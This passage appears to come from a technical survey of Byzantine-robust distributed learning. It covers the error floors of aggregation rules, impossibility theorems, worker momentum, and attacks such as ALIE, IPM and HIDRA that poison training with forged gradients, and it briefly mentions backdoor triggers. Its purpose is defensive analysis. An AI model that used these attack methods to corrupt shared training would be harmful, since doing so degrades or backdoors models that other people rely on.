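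Allouah and colleagues analyse full gradients, which removes the noise, and obtain a limit of 4κG² plus a term that vanishes with more steps. The 4κG² floor comes entirely from differences between honest workers' gradients. If the workers also share the same data, G is zero, and training reaches a stationary point for any finite κ, even with attackers.

The floor in the guarantee can be much larger than the error a run actually ends with. In the bowl example, the squared gradient ends at 0.25², or about 0.06. With four attackers and 20 honest workers, even the best possible κ is 0.25, which makes the third term 0.63, about ten times too high. The median's own κ would make it even higher. The gap arises because the guarantee has to cover every noise distribution, and normal noise is far from the worst. The theorem still correctly separates the errors that more steps can remove from the error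 that remains however long the run is. In the same example, the second term is only 0.0004.

One of Ruan and colleagues' experiments shows that noise can hurt robust rules even without an attack. They trained a small network on MNIST using 17 honest workers with similar data and single-image batches. Training with robust rules did much worse than a baseline that averaged the workers' vectors. Bias is probably not the whole explanation, because the baseline also used momentum, and Krum and the median lose some of the benefit of averaging.

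An upper bound can't prove that every rule has the floor. The bowl example shows that a rule with a constant bias has it, but doesn't settle whether a better rule that sees only the current step could avoid it, or what effect giving workers a memory of earlier steps would have.

### Small gradients in bad places

The theorem concerns the length of the gradient, and a short gradient does not guarantee a low loss. A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, can be a good minimum, a poor one, or a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Allouah and colleagues explain that researchers aim for stationary points because finding the lowest point of a nonconvex loss is computationally intractable in general.

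This problem does not arise for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss. A short gradient then implies a nearly optimal model. Ruan and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for such losses, in which the floor on the loss is proportional to κS/μ. The bowl satisfies the condition, but a loss with several minima of different quality does not, because the gradient is zero at a poor minimum even though the loss there is above its lowest value.

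On such a loss, drift can determine which minimum the parameter reaches. A constant bias b has the same effect as adding the term bx to the loss, which tilts it. Suppose a parameter has settled in a good valley, and the ridge around it rises with a slope of 0.2 over a distance of 10. Honest noise of the size used above would practically never carry the parameter over this ridge. But a bias of 0.25 pushes uphill more strongly than the slope pushes back at every point, so the parameter climbs by 0.005 per step, crosses the ridge after about 2,000 steps, and slides into the next valley, which may be much worse.

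If the far side is no steeper, the true gradient never exceeds 0.25 along this path. The average in the theorem stays small and the theorem holds, but none of its terms depend on which valley the model is in.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* made this argument in 2018, before either attack appeared. It argued that convergence is not enough, because attackers can let a run converge as the proofs guarantee and still steer it to an ineffective model. The paper's own attack relied on one very large change to a single parameter, but the argument applies equally to a small bias in every parameter. The paper also notes that random errors often help SGD by moving the model out of poor minima. A bias can move the model out of a good minimum in the same way, and attackers can keep it up for as long as they like.

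A small average also guarantees only that at least one model during the run had a small gradient, not that the last one did. Allouah and colleagues therefore have the server keep the model at which the combined vector was shortest. Their theorem guarantees that this model's gradient is small, up to the error floor. Under a constant bias, however, the combined vector is shortest where the bias cancels the true gradient, so the server would keep the model at which the attackers had made training stop.

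These guarantees do not cover backdoors. The loss in the theorems is computed on the honest workers' data, which does not include images with the attackers' trigger. A model could minimize that loss and still give the attackers' answer whenever the trigger appears.

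## Could a better rule that sees only the current step avoid this?

No rule of this kind can avoid an error floor on every problem. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved this in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. For any such rule, they construct a training problem on which attackers keep the model away from the optimum. The problem can be as simple as a bowl with one parameter. If the bowl has curvature μ and the honest gradients have standard deviation σ, then after t steps

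$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^\star) \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here x* is the optimum, δ is the attacker share, and c is a constant that depends on neither the rule nor the number of steps.

### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem applies to every permutation-invariant method. Suppose the server keeps a table of everything it receives, with a row for each step and a column for each worker. A method is permutation-invariant if shuffling the vectors within each row, even in a different order for each row, doesn't change the resulting model. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all qualify because their output doesn't depend on which worker sent each vector.

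Karimireddy and colleagues remark that every memoryless method is permutation-invariant, because a worker's number is uninformative unless the server links it to what that worker sent before. There are trivial exceptions, such as a server that always copies worker 7. It needs no memory, and shuffling the workers' gradients would change its output, but attackers would only have to take over that one worker.

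Some methods with memory are permutation-invariant too. The theorem still applies to a server that averages its combined updates over many steps or stores every vector it receives, unless the server also tracks who sent each vector. The theorem does not cover a server that can test updates on its own clean data, but Ruan and colleagues point out that such data is often unavailable. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) still cites the theorem as the reason permutation-invariant methods alone cannot ensure convergence.

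### Two cases the server cannot tell apart

The proof describes an all-honest case and an attacked case that give the server the same data but have different optima. Example values are δ = 0.2, σ = 1 and μ = 0.01.

In the all-honest case, a worker's gradient is usually μx, but with probability δ/6, or one in 30, it is μx − 5.48. The value 5.48 is σ/√(δ/6), which keeps the standard deviation just under 1. These rare gradients lower the average to μx − 0.183, where 0.183 is σ√(δ/6). The loss with this average gradient has its minimum at x = 0.183/0.01, or about 18.3.

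In the attacked case, the loss is ½μx², with its minimum at zero, and honest workers send exactly μx. A fifth of the workers are attackers. At each step they draw a number from the same distribution as the number of rare gradients in the all-honest case. That many attackers send μx − 5.48, and the other attackers send μx.

The server receives the same mixture in both cases, so a permutation-invariant method produces the same model in both. The median ignores the rare gradients and moves to zero, which is correct in the attacked case but wrong by 18.3 in the all-honest case. Averaging moves to 18.3 in both cases, so it is wrong only when there are attackers. The best compromise is halfway, 9.1 from the optimum in either case. The extra loss there is

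$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\delta/6}}{2\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\sigma^2}{48\mu}$$

or about 0.42. A flatter bowl makes it larger, without limit.

Shuffling hides one useful fact, which is that in the attacked case the rare gradients always come from the same fifth of the workers. In the all-honest case, practically every worker would have sent one within a few hundred steps. (This clue exists only if the attackers stay the same, and if they could change at every step, the theorem would cover all algorithms.)

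### How many workers the proof needs

The two cases match only as long as there are enough attackers to imitate the rare gradients. If 12 workers drew a rare gradient in the all-honest case, ten attackers could not have produced the same data. The theorem therefore requires

$$\delta n \;\ge\; 4(1+\log t)$$

For 10,000 steps at δ = 0.2, this means about 200 workers. Under this condition, the chance of a mismatch at any point in the run is at most one half, so the average error is at least half the figure above.

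The theorem's conclusion holds for much smaller groups than this condition suggests. With 50 workers and ten attackers, the chance that more than ten workers draw the rare gradient in a given step is less than one in a million, so the chance that it ever happens over 10,000 steps is below 1%.

### Skewed noise and normal noise

The proof uses very lopsided noise, in which rare gradients lie more than five standard deviations from the mean, all on the same side. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the noise nearly normal in ordinary image recognition with large batches, but expect heavy tails in language tasks and imbalanced datasets.

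Another experiment used an imbalanced version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Sixteen workers, all honest, trained on single-image batches. The median reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because it treated the gradients from the other eight digits as outliers.

Normal noise doesn't remove the floor. Suppose the true gradients in two cases differ by a constant b, with normal noise and a share δ of attackers in both. In each case, the attackers send values that would be more common in the other, mostly within a few standard deviations of the mean. If there are many workers, the attackers can make the two mixtures identical as long as

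$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

For δ = 0.2, this allows b = 0.64σ, so a server that chooses the halfway point has a bias of 0.32σ. This equals the median's maximum bias from Huber's formula. So for a single parameter with normal noise and many workers, no permutation-invariant method has a better worst case than the median, however many steps it runs.

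In the bowl with μ = 0.01, a bias of 0.32σ leaves the parameter 32 away from the optimum. The theorem's example gives a distance of only 9.1 because its proof uses conservative values, such as δ/6, for simplicity.

### The limit for a single step

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a limit for a single step. For any aggregation rule, attackers can cause a squared error of order δρ² for some choice of honest vectors, where ρ² is the largest expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The theorem states the limit as δρ² itself, but its proof supports at most δρ²/4, so only the order is reliable.

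A more symmetrical example gives a sharper limit. Suppose that 60% of the workers send 0, 20% send 2.31 and 20% send −2.31. The server knows that a fifth of the workers are attackers, but it can't tell whether they are the ones sending 2.31 or −2.31. The honest mean is therefore either −0.58 or 0.58, and the honest standard deviation is 1 in both cases. The safest output is 0, which is wrong by 0.58. For a general share δ, the same construction gives an unavoidable bias of

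$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}}$$

The square of this bias is σ² times m/(n − 2m), where m/(n − 2m) is the smallest κ that any rule can have. When attackers are rare, the trimmed mean's κ is within a constant factor of this minimum, so a better rule could improve on its worst-case guarantee by only a constant factor. The table compares this bias with the bias for normal noise, for a single parameter and many workers.

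| Attacker share (δ) | Unavoidable bias, normal noise | Unavoidable bias, worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.10σ |
| 5% | 0.07σ | 0.24σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.35σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.58σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.41σ |

The worst-case noise allows eight times as much bias as normal noise when 1% of workers attack, but only about one and a half times as much when 40% do.

The worst case depends on honest workers occasionally sending very large values. If every honest vector were guaranteed to have length at most ρ, the server could shorten any longer vector to length ρ and then average them all. Attackers making up a fraction δ of the workers could then cause a squared error of only about δ²ρ².

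### A lower bound that depends on κ

In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues proved a lower bound to match the κσ² error floor in their convergence theorem. It applies to training without momentum, and it puts the squared gradient at the end of a long run at order

$$\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

B measures how much honest workers' gradients differ in scale, a difference that disappears at the optimum. For example, if two workers' losses are quadratic with the same minimum and curvatures of 1.5μ and 0.5μ, one gradient is 50% above the average and the other is 50% below it, so B is 0.5.

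The proof uses only two workers, both honest. Each sends its true gradient plus or minus σ, with equal probability. The proof constructs an aggregation rule that takes the mean of the two vectors and subtracts √κ times their spread, the largest error the κ guarantee allows.

Suppose κ = 0.25, σ = 1, μ = 0.01 and B = 0. Half the time, the two errors have the same sign, the spread is zero and the rule returns the correct mean. The other half of the time, the spread is 1 and the rule subtracts 0.5. The average bias is therefore −0.25, and the parameter settles 25 from the optimum. If B is 1 instead, one worker's loss is flat and the other's has curvature 2μ. The rule then also cancels a quarter of the average gradient, and the parameter settles about 33 from the optimum, which is why the bound grows with B.

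This rule is impractical, but it shows that the κ guarantee alone can't support a better convergence bound, because at least one rule that satisfies the guarantee performs this badly. It doesn't show that the median performs this badly. With symmetric noise and no attackers, the median has no bias, even though its κ is never below 1.

Ruan and colleagues argue that κ sets the fundamental limit when it is much larger than the attacker share. This is true of the guarantee, but an individual rule may perform much better than its κ suggests. The theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it applies to every permutation-invariant method.

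### Larger batches

These results still allow a server to lower the floor by reducing σ. If every worker doubles its batch size, the variance σ² halves, and so does the floor, which is of order δσ²/μ.

Larger batches require more computation per step. Yang, Shi and Li (2023) studied this trade-off in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They fixed the total number of gradient computations, so doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers and used ALIE as the attack.

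| Images per batch | Median, no attack | Median, 3 of 8 attacking | Krum, no attack | Krum, 3 of 8 attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.3% | 33.1% | 91.1% | 38.6% |
| 64 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 90.0% | 54.2% |
| 128 | 90.4% | 66.4% | 89.7% | 56.0% |
| 256 | 89.8% | 82.5% | 89.2% | 59.3% |
| 512 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 86.2% | 83.4% |
| 1,024 | 84.1% | 80.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% |

Under attack, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised accuracy with the median by 50 percentage points. The same change lowered accuracy by five points when there were no attackers, so an operator who uses larger batches for protection loses some accuracy if no attack happens. The best batch size for the median was 32 with no attackers, 128 with one and 512 with three. All these runs used worker momentum of 0.9, so they don't show how well larger batches would work for a memoryless method.

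Yang and colleagues derive a similar pattern from a convergence bound for training with momentum. The best batch size in this bound rises with the attacker share and with the cube root of the total computation. A server with eight times as much computation should double the batch size and take four times as many steps.

They also recovered some of the accuracy lost by using large batches. Their server divides the combined vector by its length, so the learning rate alone determines how far the model moves. With the median and batches of 1,024, this raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.1% without an attack, and from 80.9% to 85.7% under ALIE.

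Reducing noise did not protect Krum from IPM. With three attackers among eight workers, accuracy was exactly 10%, the level of chance, at every batch size. Krum's proof allows only two attackers among eight, so this setting is slightly outside its guarantee. Larger batches also do not remove differences between workers' data, which remain even when every worker computes its full gradient.

### Rules whose bias does not grow with the model

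A rule can also reduce the damage in one step by using the fact that attackers all push in the same direction. If a fifth of the workers shift a million parameters by 0.3σ each, the variance of any one parameter rises by only about 1.4%, but the variance along the direction of the shift rises by about 14,400σ². The median doesn't use this larger signal because it is computed separately for each parameter, so its total bias can grow in proportion to √d in a model with d parameters.

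With a filtering rule, the server looks for such directions. It finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most, removes or downweights the vectors furthest out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. It then averages the remaining vectors. For a given attacker share, the worst bias is the honest vectors' standard deviation in their most variable direction times a constant that does not depend on d.

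That direction is hard to find in a large model. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that an exact calculation for 10,000 parameters takes about 150 seconds on one processor core, and the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical versions therefore cut each vector into chunks of perhaps 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

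The HIDRA attack exploits this shortcut. In every chunk, the attackers shift the honest mean towards zero and beyond, stopping just below the variance at which the server would start removing vectors. The bias in each chunk is limited, but a model with a million parameters has 1,000 chunks, so the total bias is about √1,000, or 32, times the bias in one. In several tests with 20% of the vectors corrupted, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than five points.

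Choudhary and colleagues thought this computational bottleneck would be hard to avoid. Two years later, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, a rule that filters whole vectors in time roughly proportional to their total size. RandEigen randomly projects the vectors into a much smaller space that roughly preserves the distances between them, then looks for the direction in which they vary most. It stops when the largest variance stabilizes, so attackers have no preset threshold to stay just below. For models with over 8,000 parameters, it was more than 300 times faster than earlier filtering. It blocked ten poisoning attacks, including HIDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

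RandEigen's proven bound is much weaker than these results. It covers attacker shares up to one twelfth, where it allows a bias of about 116 standard deviations (116σ). For normal noise and many workers, the median's worst bias at that share is 0.114σ√d, which reaches 116σ only when the model has about a million parameters (d). RandEigen's actual bias is probably far below its bound, but the proof doesn't establish that.

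The bound also depends indirectly on d when there are few workers, because Lee and colleagues measure the variance among the honest vectors in the sample. If the noise in different parameters is independent and there are far more parameters than workers, the largest sample variance in any direction is about dσ²/h, where h is the number of honest workers. With 39 honest workers and a million parameters, the standard deviation in that direction is about 160σ, and it grows with √d. It grows more slowly if the noise is concentrated in a few directions.

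The impossibility theorem would still hold even with a perfect filter of this kind. Such a filter could remove the extra damage from having many parameters, but the proof uses a problem with only one parameter. RandEigen also does not use information about who sent each vector in earlier steps, so it is permutation-invariant. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that bias each step only slightly might still succeed over a whole run.

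## Does remembering earlier steps stop the attack?

Memory makes the attacks much weaker when all honest workers draw from the same data, but it helps less when their data differ. The simplest form is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its own gradients instead of the newest one. If $g_i$ is worker i's new gradient and $u_i$ its running average, the worker computes

$$u_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,u_i$$

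and sends the result. (Papers usually write m for this average, but here m is the number of attackers.) With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the next 0.081, and so on.

The weights add up to 1, so a constant shift passes through the average unchanged. Honest sampling errors vary from batch to batch and partly cancel. The standard deviation of an honest worker's vector therefore falls from σ to

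$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

ALIE keeps its shift within the spread of the honest values, so when that spread shrinks, the shift must shrink in proportion. With five attackers among 25 workers, the attackers need eight honest values to lie beyond their own, and the honest-only formula gives z ≈ 0.25.

| β | Average age of the gradients, in steps | Honest noise | ALIE's permitted shift |
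|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.23σ | 0.058σ |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.07σ | 0.018σ |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.02σ | 0.006σ |

Attackers gain little by ignoring this limit. If they kept sending 0.25σ at β = 0.99, their values would be 3.5 of the new standard deviations above the mean. But the median can't rise above the eighth-largest honest value, which is about 0.02σ above the mean with momentum, compared with 0.31σ without it. In the bowl with σ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the worst bias would leave the parameter about 2 units from the optimum instead of 31.

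IPM weakens in a similar way. If 11 of 25 workers are attackers, they can reverse the expected median wherever the true gradient is smaller than about 1.2σ. At β = 0.9, this limit falls to 0.28σ, so training gets closer to a solution before the attack can reverse its direction.

At β = 0.9, momentum reduces noise as much as a batch 19 times larger would, without any extra computation. But the average contains gradients from older versions of the model, so the server has to take steps small enough that those gradients are still roughly right.

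### Averaging before or after the aggregation rule

In ordinary training, the server often applies momentum by combining the workers' gradients first and then averaging the results over time. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) distinguishes this from worker momentum, where each worker averages its own gradients over time before the server combines them. The order makes no difference if the server uses a plain average, but it matters a great deal if the server uses a median.

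A server that takes the median before averaging over steps applies it to raw gradients, whose full spread σ can conceal the attackers' bias. Each median can be 0.31σ too high, and averaging a hundred of them removes most of their random error but leaves the 0.31σ bias. This method also doesn't track which worker sent each gradient, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

The theorem does not cover worker momentum, because each vector combines one worker's gradients from many steps. In the all-honest case of the theorem's proof, every worker occasionally sends a gradient of μx − 5.48, so at β = 0.99 every worker's average is close to μx − 0.18 and the median is close to the true gradient. In the attacked case, the honest workers send exactly μx, while the attackers' averages, if they also use momentum, are around μx − 0.91. These do not move the median, which is again correct.

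### Centered clipping

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* combines worker momentum with a new aggregation rule, centered clipping. It starts from v, the combined vector of the previous step, and works as follows:

1. For each worker, the server computes the difference $u_i - v$.
2. If a difference is longer than a chosen radius τ, the server shortens it to length τ.
3. The server adds the average of the n differences to v.

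In symbols,

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

The server can repeat these operations, but by default it does them once. In the earlier example with five workers and two parameters, suppose v is (1.0, 2.0) and τ is 1. The server keeps the four honest differences unchanged and shortens E's from (−50, 50) to (−0.71, 0.71). The output is (0.86, 2.14), close to the honest mean of (1.0, 2.0).

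One worker can move the output by at most τ/n. The rule also needs less computation than Krum, growing with n rather than n². However, its theoretical guarantee is weak, because it only covers attacker shares up to 10% and its limit on the squared error includes a constant of 4,000. The right radius also depends on the spread of the honest vectors, and the server doesn't have that information.

Starting from the previous output does not protect centered clipping from ALIE. Karimireddy and colleagues found that, without worker momentum, ALIE significantly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every robust rule they tested, including centered clipping.

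Centered clipping behaves much like a plain average against small forgeries. Forged ALIE vectors with z below 1 are closer to the centre than honest ones, so clipping shortens the honest vectors at least as much as the forged ones. Five attackers among 25 would shift a plain average by only 0.05σ at z = 0.25, so this similarity may explain some of the rule's good results.

### A bound without a noise floor

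Karimireddy and colleagues proved that worker momentum removes the error floor if the aggregation rule's squared error is at most proportional to δρ², the limit for a single step. Leaving out constants, the squared gradient averaged over T steps is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

where S is the total noise variance, which the paper writes as σ². Four times as many steps halve this bound, and no term remains when T grows without limit.

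Attackers still slow training. With 25 workers, a 20% attacker share raises 1/n + δ from 0.04 to 0.24, so the server needs six times as many steps to reach the same bound. Adding more workers barely helps if the attacker share stays at 20%, because the sum is still 0.201 with 1,000 workers.

The theorem requires β to approach 1 as runs get longer. It sets 1 − β proportional to the step size, which shrinks as 1/√T, so making a run four times as long halves 1 − β. At a fixed β, momentum lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. In the bowl, β = 0.9 cuts the extra loss by a factor of about 19, and β = 0.99 cuts it by a factor of about 200.

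The attackers must also stay the same throughout the run. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, so that an attacker can't keep returning under new names. This is easy for a group of hospitals, but a training run that anyone can join would have to stop accepting new participants once it starts. Finally, the theorem assumes that honest workers draw from the same data.

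### Training with and without momentum

The same paper tested momentum on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using 25 workers with batches of 32 images. Five workers were attackers in the runs with ALIE or two cruder attacks, and 11 were attackers in the runs with IPM. The server used the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, centered clipping or the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

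Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, most of all against ALIE and IPM, and more momentum made training steadier. Centered clipping did best in almost every test, and under ALIE and IPM it came very close to training without attackers. The attacker shares in these tests, 20% and 44%, were well above the 10% covered by the theorem for centered clipping. The small batches made the gradients noisy, which helps the attackers but also gives momentum more noise to remove. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault independently found in experiments that momentum helped, although they had no convergence proof.

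Software often uses a slightly different formula, $u_i \leftarrow g_i + \beta u_i$. This gives the same direction but makes the vector up to ten times longer at β = 0.9. A server with centered clipping then needs a radius ten times larger to get the same result.

### Keeping a record of each worker

A server can also use memory to find the attackers and exclude them. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) does this for convex losses, which have no poor local minima. At each step, the server takes the inner product of each worker's gradient with the model's displacement from its starting point. It keeps a running total of these products for each worker and compares it with the median total.

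Noise in these totals grows as √t, while a constant bias grows as t. Suppose σ is 1 and an attacker adds 0.25 to one parameter's gradient at every step. After 100 steps, the attacker's total is off by 25, while honest totals typically differ from their mean by 10. After 10,000 steps, the figures are 2,500 and 100. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep its total deviation near √t, so its average bias per step must shrink towards zero.

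*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* extends the idea to neural networks with a method called SafeguardSGD. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one. In each window, it finds a worker whose total is close to those of more than half the workers, then excludes any worker whose total is too far from that one. It averages the gradients of the remaining workers. The paper presents SafeguardSGD as the first method to withstand two recent attacks.

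SafeguardSGD has a better bound than momentum on the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε. Its bound is proportional to (δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴, apart from logarithms, while the momentum bound is proportional to (δ + 1/n)/ε⁴. With five attackers among 25 workers, δ² + 1/n is 0.08 and δ + 1/n is 0.24. SafeguardSGD can also provably escape saddle points if the server adds a little random noise to each step, but the bound on the number of steps is then larger by a factor of d, the number of parameters.

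These advantages depend on stronger assumptions. Every honest gradient must lie within a fixed distance of the true one. The SafeguardSGD paper notes that its results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution, so Karimireddy and colleagues go too far when they object that the assumption excludes even normally distributed noise. The theory still doesn't cover heavy-tailed noise, which is more likely in language tasks.

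Karimireddy and colleagues also consider permanent exclusion risky. The server could instead clear its list of suspects at the end of each window, but then the results depend on the window length. Differences between workers' data cause another problem. A hospital with unusual patients sends gradients that differ from the others' in the same direction at every step, so its total grows like an attacker's.

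### Correcting old gradients

Variance reduction deals with the main weakness of momentum, that the average contains outdated gradients. Each worker computes the gradient of its new batch twice, once at the current model and once at the previous one. The difference between the two shows how the gradient has changed, and the worker uses it to update its old average:

$$u_i \leftarrow g_i(x_t) + \beta\,\bigl(u_i - g_i(x_{t-1})\bigr)$$

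With this correction, the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁴. Reaching a gradient ten times shorter therefore takes about 1,000 times as many steps instead of 10,000. Each step requires two gradient computations. The theory also requires the gradient of every batch to change smoothly.

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, combine the correction with a second round of averaging. They trained a simple binary classifier with 20 workers, eight of them attackers, who used ALIE, IPM and two other attacks. The combination converged faster than double averaging alone, and both did better than earlier methods. It's unclear how well this would work for large networks. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, cite earlier evidence that variance reduction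 performs poorly in deep learning.

### Honest workers with different data

Neither momentum nor variance reduction removes the error floor that comes from data heterogeneity. If two hospitals have different patients, their true gradients differ at every step, and averaging over time preserves this difference just as it preserves an attacker's bias.

Suppose honest workers' true gradients for a parameter have a standard deviation of 0.3σ around their mean, in addition to the sampling noise. At β = 0.99 the noise falls to 0.07σ, but the total spread is still 0.31σ. With five attackers among 25 workers, ALIE's permitted shift is 0.08σ, more than four times the 0.018σ possible if all workers had the same data distribution. Raising β to 0.999 hardly changes this shift.

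Ruan and colleagues proved in April 2026 how this affects a whole run. Their theorem covers worker momentum with any rule that has a finite κ, including Krum and the median. If the differences between workers' true gradients stay below a fixed limit G, the average squared gradient is at most of order

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\gamma T} + \gamma(1+\kappa)S + \kappa G^2$$

Without momentum, the floor was proportional to κ(S + G²). With momentum, the noise S is multiplied by the step size γ, so smaller steps reduce its effect but don't change κG². The theorem sets the momentum parameter to β = 1 − 32γL, so a server using β = 0.9 would have to take steps of 1/(320L).

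A server can't get below this floor by remembering earlier steps. Suppose that at every step, 13 of 17 workers pull a parameter towards 0 and the other four pull it equally hard towards 10. If the four are attackers, the best value for the honest workers is 0. If the four are honest and four of the 13 are attackers, the best value is 4 × 10/13, or about 3.1. The server receives the same vectors from the same workers in both cases, so whatever value it chooses is wrong by at least 1.5 in one of them.

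Ruan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order κG² for training with momentum, again by constructing an unfavourable aggregation rule. They also cite an earlier bound that applies to any algorithm. In the simplest case, it is of order G² × m/(n − 2m). With four attackers among 17 workers, m/(n − 2m) is 0.44.

The floor vanishes if G is zero, which can happen even when workers hold different data. A very large model may fit every worker's data at once, so all their gradients reach zero at the same point. Otsuka and colleagues consider this common in modern deep learning, where models have more parameters than they need.

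The MNIST experiments by Ruan and colleagues separate the two floors. They tested the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median. With similar data across workers, single-image batches and no attackers, these rules did much worse than a plain average of the honest workers' momentum, but adding worker momentum brought them close to that baseline. With very different data and batches of 64 images, also without attackers, momentum made almost no difference, and the rules did worse than the baseline with or without it.

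They then made four of the 17 workers attack, using ALIE, reversed gradients or false labels. The workers had very different data and used batches of one image. Momentum reduced the error under every attack, but the error stayed above the baseline's. They found the same with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and batches of four images. Batches this small are much noisier than those in ordinary training, so momentum would probably help less in practice.

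### Too much momentum

Malinovsky and colleagues got less favourable results. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 steps with 25 workers, five of them attackers, and very different data on each worker. The server averaged the workers' vectors in random pairs and then took the geometric median. The study compares SGD with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix's update to be about equally large in every direction. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under IPM with ε = 0.1.

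| β | SGD, no attack | SGD, IPM | Muon, no attack | Muon, IPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.1% | 43.7% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| 0.7 | 50.6% | 42.5% | 88.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.9 | 39.8% | 31.8% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| 0.97 | 17.8% | 16.4% | 78.3% | 63.9% |

Under attack, SGD did best with no momentum. Muon did best at β = 0.7, but the attack reduced its accuracy more when the workers used more momentum. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which apply when the number of steps grows and the step size shrinks along with 1 − β. These runs were short and used the same learning rate for every β. Most of the spread between workers probably came from differences in their data, which momentum can't average away. The comparison with the runs without an attack is also imperfect, because those runs divided the data among 25 honest workers instead of 20.

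The choice of aggregation rule mattered more than momentum. With Muon and β = 0.9, accuracy under IPM was 83.9% with the geometric median, 81.8% with centered clipping, 60.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 22.7% with Krum. A plain average reached 88.8%, as expected when a fifth of the workers send only −0.1 times the honest mean.

The server can make the median much more resistant to attack by mixing the vectors first. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each worker's vector with an average of the vectors closest to it. This reduces the differences between honest workers' vectors that attackers can exploit. For the median without random pairing, mixing raised accuracy under IPM from 22.3% to 83.6%.

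ALIE with a shift of only 0.1σ did little damage to Muon, lowering accuracy on its worst class from 72.4% to 69.5%. It did more damage to a version of SGD that makes every step the same length, lowering overall accuracy from 49.0% to 34.4% even with worker momentum of 0.9.

Malinovsky and colleagues also tested their small language model, trained on short children's stories, with two attackers among the nine workers. After 300 steps with β = 0.9, Muon's perplexity was 2.55 without an attack, 2.71 under ALIE and 2.70 under IPM. SGD's was 11.62, 11.63 and 11.96, but SGD had learned so little by then that the attacks had little to damage.

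In a longer run of 1,200 steps, the attackers used IPM with ε = 5. Muon's perplexity hardly changed, from 1.875 to 1.876. But perplexity also rose only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.32, with AdamW, a standard optimizer that the study ran without worker momentum. So this is weak evidence that worker momentum helps, particularly since a geometric median handles such large forged vectors well.

### When only some workers take part

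Worker momentum can fail if only a few workers take part in each step, as is usual with phones, because attackers may then outnumber honest workers. Suppose five of 25 workers are attackers. If each worker takes part with a probability of 10%, attackers outnumber honest workers about once in 14 steps. If that probability is 50%, this happens about once in 2,200 steps.

Otsuka and colleagues solve this by having the server store the last momentum vector from every worker. At each step, the server applies its aggregation rule to all 25 vectors, old and new, so attackers never supply more than five of them. The server also shrinks each stored vector a little at every step, and a worker that takes part gives its new gradient extra weight to compensate. Together, these two changes reproduce ordinary momentum on average.

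The tests of DeMoA used 20% attackers and five attacks, including ALIE and IPM. With centered clipping and 10% participation, DeMoA trained a ResNet-18 stably on CIFAR-10 and usually reached the highest accuracy of the methods compared. Two other methods, one of which used momentum, combined only the current participants' vectors. Attackers outnumbered honest participants at some point in the first epoch, and both methods collapsed. DeMoA did poorly with some other aggregation rules.

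Its convergence theorem covers far fewer attackers than these tests use. Otsuka and colleagues give an example with very low participation in which the theorem allows only about one attacker per 600 workers. The usual error floor from differences in workers' data remains, though low participation doesn't raise it. The server must also store one vector per worker, which for a ResNet-18 takes about 1 gigabyte with 25 workers but 45 terabytes with a million phones.

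## How do attackers adapt to defences with memory?

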